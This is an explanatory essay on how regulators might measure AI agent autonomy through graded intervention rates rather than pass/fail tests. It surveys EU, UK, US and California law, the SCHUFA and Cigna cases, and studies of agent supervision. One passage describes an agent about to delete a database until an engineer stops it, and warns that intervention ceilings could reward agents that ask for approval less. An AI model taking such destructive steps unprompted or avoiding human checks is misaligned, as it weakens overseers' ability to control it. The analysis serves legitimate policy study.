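# Graded intervention-rate measures as an alternative to pass/fail autonomy thresholds in AI regulation

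## Autonomy tests in AI regulation and what grading them would change

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can send an email rather than only draft it, run code, fill in forms on a website or place orders, and it can work through many steps towards a goal that a person has set. People who write rules for such systems often want to know how autonomous they are, which roughly means how far they work without people. They usually treat this as a yes-or-no question, which creates a pass/fail threshold that puts a system either wholly inside a legal category or wholly outside it.

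A regulator could instead use a graded measure of autonomy, with many possible values. The most literal way is to count interventions. An intervention is any act by which a person changes, approves, corrects, stops or takes over an AI system's work after the task has begun. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by a stated unit of work, such as tasks, sessions or decisions. If people step in 30 times over 100 tasks, the rate is 0.3 per task. A law could set a cut-off, say 0.1, at which a duty begins or changes.

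The word "agent" is too loosely defined for regulation to rely on it alone. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that even leading AI companies emphasize different features. OpenAI defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic focuses on a language model directing its own process and choice of tools. In answering questions about the EU's AI Act, the European Commission says there is broad agreement that an agent takes in input from its environment and acts in ways that may affect that environment, but that the term has no legal definition. Drafters therefore use autonomy, which systems can have to varying degrees.

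Autonomy has a narrower meaning in policy texts than in philosophy. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) call it decision autonomy, meaning the ability of an AI system to implement decisions without human oversight. The system doesn't have to choose its own goals. A trading bot that places orders all night unsupervised has plenty of decision autonomy, even though its owner chose all its goals.

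### The tool-AI proposal

A test for autonomy is hardest to avoid in proposals to confine AI to tools. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should stop companies from building smarter-than-human general AI and steer them towards what he calls Tool AI. He thinks the worst dangers arise when a system combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, so a system that lacks one of them can be very useful and still manageable. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a system that knows a great deal about everything but leaves all the acting to its user is general and intelligent but passive. Only autonomy is still in dispute for the most capable general-purpose models, so somebody has to decide whether a given model has it.

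Aguirre describes autonomy as a spectrum, from passive tools that supply information to agents that act with little outside input or oversight, but his draft rules divide it at a single point. Developers of systems high in all three properties would bear strict, joint and several liability, meaning they are liable for harm without proof of fault and every party responsible for the product shares that liability. A developer who shows that its system is "passive" would instead face ordinary fault-based liability.

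The licensing tiers work the same way. If a model is strong in generality and intelligence but weak in autonomy, the developer must register with a national authority before training it and, before deployment, needs independent audits and an approved safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level). If the model is strong in all three, the developer must get its safety and security plan approved before training, and the finished system must meet further specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove.

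Under one test, a system is passive if, "even under modest modification", it can hardly act or carry out complicated multi-step tasks unless a person is directly involved and in control. Under the other, a system is strongly autonomous if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform", multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention. Both tests depend on what a system can do, or could do after minor changes, and not on how much supervision it actually gets. Under this wording, a firm that paid staff to check every action of a capable agent would still be running a strongly autonomous system.

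A yes-or-no autonomy test may do little to distinguish between systems. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, but he also notes that developers can turn language models into agents by adding software around them, called wrappers. He thinks general AI systems behaved like tools up to early 2025 mostly because they weren't competent enough for anyone to entrust them with complex actions. That explanation weakens as models become more competent. He also concedes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If he is right, few of the most capable general models will fall in the passive category, and the test will give the same answer for nearly all of them. A finer measure then looks attractive, though it would not measure the same thing as the yes-or-no test.

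### The EU AI Act and the NIST definition

The EU's AI Act mentions autonomy in its basic definition. In the wording adopted in 2024, Article 3(1) describes an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's own explanation, which Cihon and colleagues quote, is that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. So the Act recognises degrees. But the definition attaches no duty to any particular degree; it is the way into the Act as a whole. Whether a system then counts as high-risk depends on the product it is part of or on its use, in law enforcement or employment for example. (Data-protection and hiring laws pose a yes-or-no question of their own, about whether a person took part in a decision.)

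Autonomy also appears in the Act's rules for powerful general-purpose models, which place extra risk-management duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model above a set threshold belongs in that class, and it also lets the Commission designate individual models using criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission's page for *Recital 111* gives examples of those criteria: the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools the model has access to. According to the Commission, autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", but it makes an overall assessment, so no stated level of autonomy triggers designation. The assessment can therefore consider degrees of autonomy, but it results in a yes-or-no status. The Act has since changed in other respects. The European Union's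 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, describes its amendments as targeted and lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and new prohibited practices among them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described full autonomy more specifically than the EU did. Its 2005 guidance, as Cihon and colleagues quote it, reserves the term for a system that its makers expect to accomplish its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". The guidance characterizes levels of autonomy by factors such as mission complexity and environmental difficulty.

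Two parts of that definition would cause problems in a statute. First, full autonomy is easier to achieve when the mission is smaller, so a robot vacuum cleaner is fully autonomous with respect to one living room. Second, the definition relies on what people expect of the system, which points to what its designers intend. Read literally, it would still class a machine as fully autonomous if an operator had to rescue it ten times a day.

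### Capability, permission and practice

Drafters have been using "autonomy" to mean several different things. A rule could measure what a model can do unaided, what a particular deployment permits it to do, or how much people intervene in practice. These measures can give completely different results for the same system.

Evaluators test capability by giving a model a task and no help. Aguirre's two tests concern capability, and so, mostly, does a designation under Annex XIII, since it applies to the model rather than to any one customer's use of it. Lassiter and Bent report an argument by Feng and colleagues that designers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. The same model can wait for approval at every step or run until the job is done, so a benchmark score can't show how autonomous a product is.

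Permission is set in an agent's configuration, and an outsider can often read it from the code. Cihon and colleagues did so for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which every agent has a setting for human input. An agent set to "always" seeks input from a person after each step, one set to "terminate" continues until it receives a command to stop, and one set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone. Three researchers scored ten applications built on the framework. Seven fell in the group whose agents never consult the user, one in the middle group and two in the group that always consults. The raters agreed reasonably well on this attribute (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

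This kind of inspection costs little, and nobody has to run a possibly dangerous agent to do it. But it can't show how an agent is supervised in practice. An AutoGen agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, so even an agent on the most closely supervised setting can run unsupervised. The categories are also coarse. Dream Team, a software-development application, went into the "never" group although one of its sub-agents requires a person. Cihon and colleagues wonder whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

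Intervention rates measure how a system is supervised in practice, based on a record of approvals, corrections, stops and takeovers while it is working. Lassiter and Bent include a human intervention rate in their list of safety metrics and describe it as the frequency with which a supervisor "must step in". But a log can't establish that a supervisor had to step in. It records supervision given, which is the human input a system actually received. Supervision needed, which is the input the system requires to work acceptably, has to be inferred. The rate depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, so it can be high because the supervisor is nervous, even if the agent is good, or low because nobody is watching.

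Suppose an accounts department has an agent that can pay invoices by itself, but company policy requires a clerk to approve each payment. The agent is highly autonomous in what it can do but hardly autonomous in what it is permitted to do. One morning the clerk approves 200 invoices without opening any of them. The log shows 200 interventions, all of them nominal approvals, meaning sign-offs with no real examination behind them. The next day a more careful clerk reads all 200 invoices, approves 194 and rejects six. The raw count of interventions is still 200, although the supervision was much more thorough.

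Replacing a test like Aguirre's with an intervention rate would shift the test from the model itself to its use in a particular workplace. The same model could then count as a tool at one company and an autonomous agent at another, and the company using it would be at least as responsible for the classification as the company that built it. Because no rate exists until the system is in use, the measure could not trigger duties that apply before training, as Aguirre's strictest ones do. A rate also would not show what a model could "easily be made to" do, since a firm can withdraw its supervisors overnight without changing the figures already recorded.

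Regulators can use an intervention rate to govern how a system operates, by setting licence terms, the frequency of audits and perhaps liability after an accident. For these purposes it has an advantage over a capability test, because the harm a system does in an accounts department, for example, depends on whether anyone reads the invoices.

### Intervention floors and intervention ceilings

A legislature that decides to use intervention rates must still decide whether more or less intervention counts in a system's favor. Under an intervention floor, a system stays in the lightly regulated class only if people intervene at least a set amount. For instance, a tool-AI law might count an agent as a tool as long as people intervene at least 10 times per 100 tasks. Under an intervention ceiling, a system may operate only if it needs no more than a set amount of intervention. A city might let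 a company run delivery robots without human minders once a trial shows that the robots need help at most once per 100 deliveries.

These two rules reward opposite behaviour. Suppose two firms run the same agent on 1,000 tasks in a month, and staff intervene 200 times at one firm and five times at the other. Under a floor of 10 interventions per 100 tasks, the first firm keeps its light treatment and the second loses it. Under a ceiling of 1 per 100, the second firm gets its permit and the first is refused. Firms therefore have a reason to change how many interventions they record, and the easiest ways to do so don't make the agent safer. They can raise the count by adding a confirmation box that staff click through, or lower it by telling staff to hold back.

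Floors and ceilings differ in their view of human input as well as in their incentives. A floor treats human input as a safeguard, so the relevant quantity is how much real supervision the system gets. A ceiling treats it as a symptom of a machine that isn't ready, so the relevant quantity is how much supervision the system needs, and a low count is evidence of low need only if somebody attentive was in a position to step in. A proposal to regulate "by intervention rate" needs to specify which quantity it means, because that choice will determine what firms do.

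A regulator could impose both on the same system, but would have to watch for systems that fall in the gap between them. With the numbers above converted to a common unit of work, an agent that needs and gets five interventions per 100 tasks is too independent to count as a tool but still needs too much help to operate unsupervised. That may be the right result for a system in transition, but the regulator should choose it deliberately.

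The advantage of grading is clearest near the threshold. If an agent's intervention rate falls from 30 per 100 tasks to 18 and then to 12 over three quarters, a regulator with a threshold of 10 can see that the agent is approaching it, while a pass/fail test would have classified the agent as a tool all three times. Duties can also increase as the rate falls, with more reporting at 15 and an outside audit at 10, instead of all starting at once. Ordered levels, such as the SAE levels for driving automation, are a coarser way to do this. A pass/fail test offers certainty and is cheap to enforce. A developer can find out where it stands before spending the money, and an inspector has to establish only one fact, without collecting logs or arguing over whether a click was an intervention. Grading still needs a cut-off for any duty that starts at a particular rate, and a firm just on the wrong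 side of it will have every reason to dispute the count.

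## Yes-or-no legal tests of human involvement

Several laws on automated decisions already depend on whether a person took part, so they show how firms and regulators behave under a pass/fail threshold. They mostly concern software that scores or ranks people for loans or jobs, and the older ones predate AI agents. But a regulator applying them faces much the same problem as one trying to classify an agent, because someone has to judge whether the human did enough for the decision to count as human.

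### "Solely" automated decisions in EU law

The best-known test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, it must provide safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human step in and to contest the outcome. It must also give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

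All these duties depend on the word "solely". Read literally, it would let a firm escape them by having an employee press a button before each rejection goes out. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data-protection regulators, issued guidelines to prevent this. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, reports that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles, and that oversight is meaningful only if the overseer has the authority and competence to change the decision. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection regulator, restates the guidelines and adds that the overseer should consider all the relevant data, and that the firm should record the degree of human involvement and the stage at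 which it occurs. Regulators therefore already expect firms to record human involvement by degree, even though the legal result is still yes or no.

The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed the draft guidelines' line on fabricated involvement but thought the guidelines needed strengthening. It wanted them to distinguish more firmly between a loan decision that a human makes from a machine-produced profile and one that an algorithm makes without meaningful human input. This is understandable because, if the human always followed the profile, an applicant could not tell which process had turned her down.

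The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA didn't owe her an explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might have owed her one, but it generally wouldn't have had the information.

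The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would let firms get around Article 22 by dividing the work between a company that scores and a company that decides. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

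The ruling closed one loophole but didn't settle how much human involvement is enough. As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and the difficult issue was whether a score could be a decision. The Court treated the score as the decision, and no human was involved at that stage, so it didn't have to say what a bank clerk must do to count as sufficiently involved. The ruling also made SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use the score, much as an intervention rate would make an agent's classification depend on the workplace where it is used.

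"In almost all cases" is a rough measure of how often the final outcome follows the machine's output. The Court didn't set a percentage. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 low scorers is presumably drawing strongly on the score, but it is unclear whether a bank that refuses 80 is. High agreement also doesn't prove that the clerks are idle, because clerks who read every file carefully will still refuse most low scorers if the scores are good. A regulator would need to know something about the review itself to tell a careful bank from a careless one.

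### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament thus wrote into statute an idea that EU regulators had put only in guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling.

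Parliament also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A firm may now leave most significant decisions to a machine, as long as it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removes the existing right to meaningful human involvement in all other significant decisions. That is a real loss for the people affected, but a firm that can lawfully admit that a machine decided has less reason to stage a human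 review.

Firms also keep some duties when a decision is not solely automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, treats human review both as what determines whether a decision is solely automated and as a compliance task in its own right under data-protection law. Many decisions outside Article 22 still carry duties of human review and transparency, so a public body can't treat a reviewer's presence as a full exemption.

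The Act does not define "meaningful", but the Secretary of State can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The new provisions don't apply to decisions taken before February 2026, so there is little experience of them so far.

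The same section has a much looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore fall outside the category if an officer had a button to approve it, even if the officer never looked at the screen. The general UK test depends on what the person actually did, so the same process could count as automated at a bank but not at an intelligence agency.

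### California's rules for businesses and employers

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) changed its test of human involvement while drafting its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology." Its November 2024 proposal covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. Businesses objected, and the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), wanted the agency to let people opt out only of significant decisions "made without human involvement" that pose a significant privacy risk.

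The final rules are close to that request on human involvement. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. Substantial replacement means using the technology's output "to make a decision without human involvement" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025). CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to concentrate on a higher-risk use, align with other jurisdictions and make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. The agency reserved the right to revisit the definition.

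A business stays outside the rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people before using the technology, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain the technology's logic and the outcome on request. An inspector could check the reviewer's knowledge and authority from training records and job descriptions. The review itself is harder to check because the inspector would have to know what happened in each case. The requirements begin on 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), so there are no compliance figures yet.

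California has since passed a separate law for employers, Senate Bill 947, which distinguishes more levels of reliance on software. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said it would be the first such law in the nation. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that the governor signed it on 30 September 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the worker must receive written notice. An employer that relies on the system less than that has neither duty.

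So the duty depends roughly on the degree of reliance, which is a small step towards grading. Corroboration also requires more than a signature, because the reviewer has to find support for the output and the employer can't use the output without it. But the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review predicts litigation over the phrase. Until courts settle its meaning, an employer can simply reply to any complaint that the score was one factor among many. The law is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here!*

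### New York City's hiring law

Most of the evidence on what employers do under a test of this type comes from New York City. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor to check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio.

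A tool falls under the law if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted this phrase to cover employers who rely on the tool's score or ranking alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

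An employer can avoid all three tests without changing the software. If it gives the tool's score 45% of the weight, the interview 35% and the CV 20%, the tool is covered. If it changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, and doesn't let the score overrule anything, the tool is no longer covered, even though the score may still determine who gets the job in most cases. Few hiring managers write down their weights, so an outsider would find it hard to show that the employer was wrong about its own process.

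*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how many employers publicly complied with the law. Its researchers came from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports (Consumer Reports, *New Research*). A few months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and transparency notices from 13 (3%).

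The researchers were careful not to describe these figures as mass lawbreaking. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept the results private. It might also have sent its notices by email, where the students would not have seen them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the firms that comply but not those that break the law.

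The discretion may also have skewed the published results. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

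The state's later audit suggests that official inspectors struggled as well. DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits, writes in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Office of the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the auditors judged enforcement ineffective. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city department had looked at 32 companies and flagged one compliance issue, while the state's auditors identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. The city has since promised more proactive enforcement.

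The yes-or-no test was only partly to blame for this. The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and job seekers rarely know enough to complain. A graded measure would have done no better if employers could choose whether to report it. The mistake was to make disclosure depend on whether the law covered an employer's use of the software. If every employer using hiring software had to file a short return stating how it used the output, a missing return would itself be a violation, and inspectors would at least know where to look.

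### Cigna and the one-second review

Even when a firm does put a human in the process, that person may spend little time on each decision. In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described how the large insurer Cigna handled this in a 2023 ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. An algorithm flagged claims for treatments that Cigna didn't accept for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the system sped up payment for common, relatively cheap treatments.

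At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 150 doctors for those two months.

Every one of these claims would have a tick in its "human reviewed" box. An intervention rate wouldn't help either, since it would count every sign-off in full, as it would for the clerk who approved 200 unread invoices. The time figure shows that something is wrong, because nobody can open a patient's file, read it and compare it with the policy in about a second.

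Time records are better evidence that a doctor did not review a claim than that one did. If a claim stays on the screen for ten minutes, the doctor may have read it carefully or left the room. An average can also hide a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones. Some denials may need only a glance, if the mismatch is a simple coding matter, which is roughly how Cigna would defend its system. But then the insurer should have to explain why a glance is enough, and without the time record nobody would think to ask. Further checks, such as testing whether reviewers catch planted errors, are needed to distinguish nominal approval from quick but competent work.

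### How far the yes-or-no test can be defended

The case for these tests is strongest from the point of view of the person affected by the decision. "A human being must decide this" is a rule that anyone can understand, and unlike an average, it applies to each decision separately. An insurer's doctors may spend ten minutes on a typical claim but only one second on yours, and you would want a remedy for yours. The CJEU also reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

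Such a right is useful only to people who can find out whether a firm has respected it, and most people can't. OQ had to go to a regulator and then to court, and her case depended partly on how often banks generally followed low scores. A rejected job applicant in New York usually can't tell whether a tool ranked her, let alone how much weight the employer gave the ranking. Enforcing one person's right may therefore require records of thousands of decisions.

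Defenders can also reply that lawmakers can tighten the test by defining "meaningful", as regulators in the EU and California have tried to do. This works against the crudest evasions, since a doctor who signs off denials in batches without opening the files would plainly fail a requirement like California's to review the output and other relevant information. It works much less well against a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a file and agrees with the machine 98% of the time. Authority, competence and analysis all come in degrees, so a court applying a definition built from them must decide how much is enough without a unit of measurement. Governments can also use definitions to weaken the test. California narrowed its rules after businesses complained, and a British minister can declare a weak form of review meaningful as easily as a strong one.

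The minister could also use the British power to add measurable criteria to the yes-or-no test. Regulations could provide, for instance, that human involvement is not meaningful when reviewers spend less than a stated time per case, or when they never overrule the machine's recommendation over a stated number of cases. People would keep a right that they can state in one sentence, and the regulator would have something to count. The minister would still face the difficulty of choosing exact thresholds, and some firms would have their reviewers spend only just over the minimum time on each case.

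## Counting interventions per task, per session and per decision

A regulator that wants an intervention rate for a hiring tool or an AI agent first has to specify how firms should calculate it. The rate is the number of interventions divided by the units of work. The regulator therefore has to decide which events to log as interventions, whether to distinguish those started by the person from those started by the agent, what unit of work to divide by, and which tasks to include. If the regulator leaves these choices to firms, two honest firms running the same agent could report rates several times apart.

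### What counts as one intervention

People don't always intervene in separate acts. Suppose an agent is booking a trip on a website, and its user takes the mouse, changes the dates, picks another hotel and then lets the agent carry on. If she clicked six times, that could count as one intervention or six. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) would count it as one, because it defines an intervention as a continuous stretch in which the human is in control. The paper calculates frequency by dividing the number of these stretches by the total number of actions, and intensity by dividing the human's actions by the agent's. If the agent took 20 actions and the user took six, the frequency is 1 in 26 and the intensity is 0.3. The paper also reports a handback rate, which is the share of interventions after which the agent resumes work. This distinguishes a user who fixes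 a date from one who gives up on the agent and books the trip herself.

This definition covers takeovers but not advice. A user who types "wrong airport" changes what the agent does without taking control. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyzes real users' sessions with coding agents, distinguishes interrupting an agent while it is working from pushing back after it finishes its turn. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, more often than they interrupted, so a log of interruptions alone would omit most corrections.

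The count also depends on who answers when an agent gets stuck. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that translates programs from C to Rust. When the managing agent can't solve a problem, it asks the user for help. A second AI agent, standing in for the user, intercepts the request and handles it if it is routine. Across six programs, the stand-in resolved 96 of 125 requests and a person handled the other 29. That is an average of 4.8 interventions per program if only human help counts, and 20.8 if every request does. The count of 29 excludes four quick fixes, such as restarting an agent that had hung, but includes three other restarts.

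The lower figure is the correct measure of human intervention, since an AI stand-in is not a person. The higher figure better reflects how often the translating agents got stuck. A developer could therefore cut its intervention rate by adding a stand-in, without improving the underlying agents. The whole system would then need less supervision only if the stand-in gave good answers.

A log should record whether the agent or a human initiated each intervention. Suppose one agent asks whether it should delete a database, while another is about to delete it when an engineer notices and stops it. Each log shows one intervention, even though the first agent behaved well and the second nearly caused a disaster. An intervention ceiling that treated them alike would give the developer a reason to train its agent to ask less. How much each kind of intervention should count is a separate problem of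 weighting.

### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent A does 100 short tasks and agent B does 10 long ones, and people intervene 10 times with each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 10 |
| Length of each task | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Total agent hours | 16.7 | 50 |
| Interventions | 10 | 10 |
| Interventions per task | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Interventions per agent hour | 0.6 | 0.2 |

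B needs ten times as much intervention as A per task, but A needs three times as much as B per agent hour. A ceiling of 0.5 interventions per task would allow only A to operate, while a ceiling of 0.5 per agent hour would allow only B.

The rate per task shows how often you will have to return to a job after handing it over, and the rate per agent hour shows how often an agent will need help from whoever is on duty. But the rate per task counts a ten-minute task and an afternoon's work equally, and a firm can change it by splitting or merging tasks. The rate per agent hour depends on how fast the agent works. If a faster version of B did each task in two hours and still needed 10 interventions, its rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 per agent hour, even though it would be no less autonomous.

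Running several agents at once has the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how the company's staff use agents, reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. A researcher who steps in 12 times in an eight-hour day makes 1.5 interventions per agent hour if one agent runs throughout, but about 0.5 if 3.1 agents' worth of work is going on. Each agent does get less attention, but the researcher steps in as often as before.

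A sensible compromise is to sort tasks by how long a skilled person would take to do them, and then report the rate per task within each size band. This figure doesn't change when the agent gets faster or runs alongside others. Reporting by band also keeps changes in the mix of work from distorting the rate. If people intervene 0.05 times per short task and 0.5 times per long one, a firm that splits its tasks evenly has an overall rate of 0.275. If it shifts to 90% short tasks, the overall rate drops to 0.095 even though the agent and its supervisors are behaving as before. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate how long each task would take a person, and those estimates may be rough.

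### Mandatory gates per consequential decision

Another option is to divide by decisions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, survey AI agents that help to design molecules and sometimes run the laboratory experiments as well. They suggest reporting a mandatory human-intervention rate:

R = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential workflow decisions

A gate is mandatory if the ordinary workflow can't continue until a person acts. Consequential decisions include choosing a candidate molecule, a hypothesis, a plan, a tool or a stopping point, but not repairing a formatting error. If an agent makes 20 consequential decisions in an experiment and has to wait for approval on four of them, R, the share that needs approval, is 0.2.

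Li and colleagues' definition of a gate excludes monitoring, emergency stops and later inspection when the agent could otherwise have carried on. AutoLabs, one of the systems in the survey, writes protocols for laboratory equipment, and a person must verify each protocol before the equipment runs it, so this verification is a gate. But a chemist who watches a robot all afternoon and presses the emergency stop twice adds nothing to R.

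This rate therefore measures what the agent is permitted to do alone more than what happens in practice. This helps a regulator, who could learn much of what she needs from the workflow's design, and it means a nervous supervisor can't push the rate up. However, the rate excludes emergency stops, which are some of the best evidence that an agent needed help, and counts nominal approvals at a gate in full. A regulator using this measure would want a separate count of unplanned interventions.

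An average can also hide where the gates are. Suppose an agent runs 10 experiments with 10 consequential decisions in each and meets 10 gates, so R is 0.1. If every experiment has one gate, the agent never completes an experiment alone. If all 10 gates are in the same experiment, it may complete the other nine alone. Li and colleagues' second measure, the loop-completion rate, distinguishes these cases. It is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the whole cycle of acting and using the results with no mandatory gate, so it would be 0 in the first case and as high as 0.9 in the second.

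The result still depends heavily on which decisions count as consequential. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Suppose a session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, and the user makes seven of the first and eight of the second. A rule that treated only planning decisions as consequential would put the user's share at 70%, while a rule that counted all decisions would put it at 30%.

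### Anthropic's study of agents in use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often Anthropic's customers intervene, using data from two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other firms' software uses its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code. Anthropic couldn't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it classified each one separately. The second source, Claude Code, provided whole sessions, but only from one product that people mostly use for software engineering. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so Claude classified the data, and staff checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

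Most of the Claude Code figures are measured per turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

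Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the agent needed less help. The success figure covers only the hardest of four categories of task, whereas the intervention figure is an average per session. Session length can also vary. If the average session had become 39% shorter, interventions per session would have fallen from 5.4 to 3.3 with no change in how often people intervened per hour of work.

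More experienced customers used full auto-approval more often, letting the agent act without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

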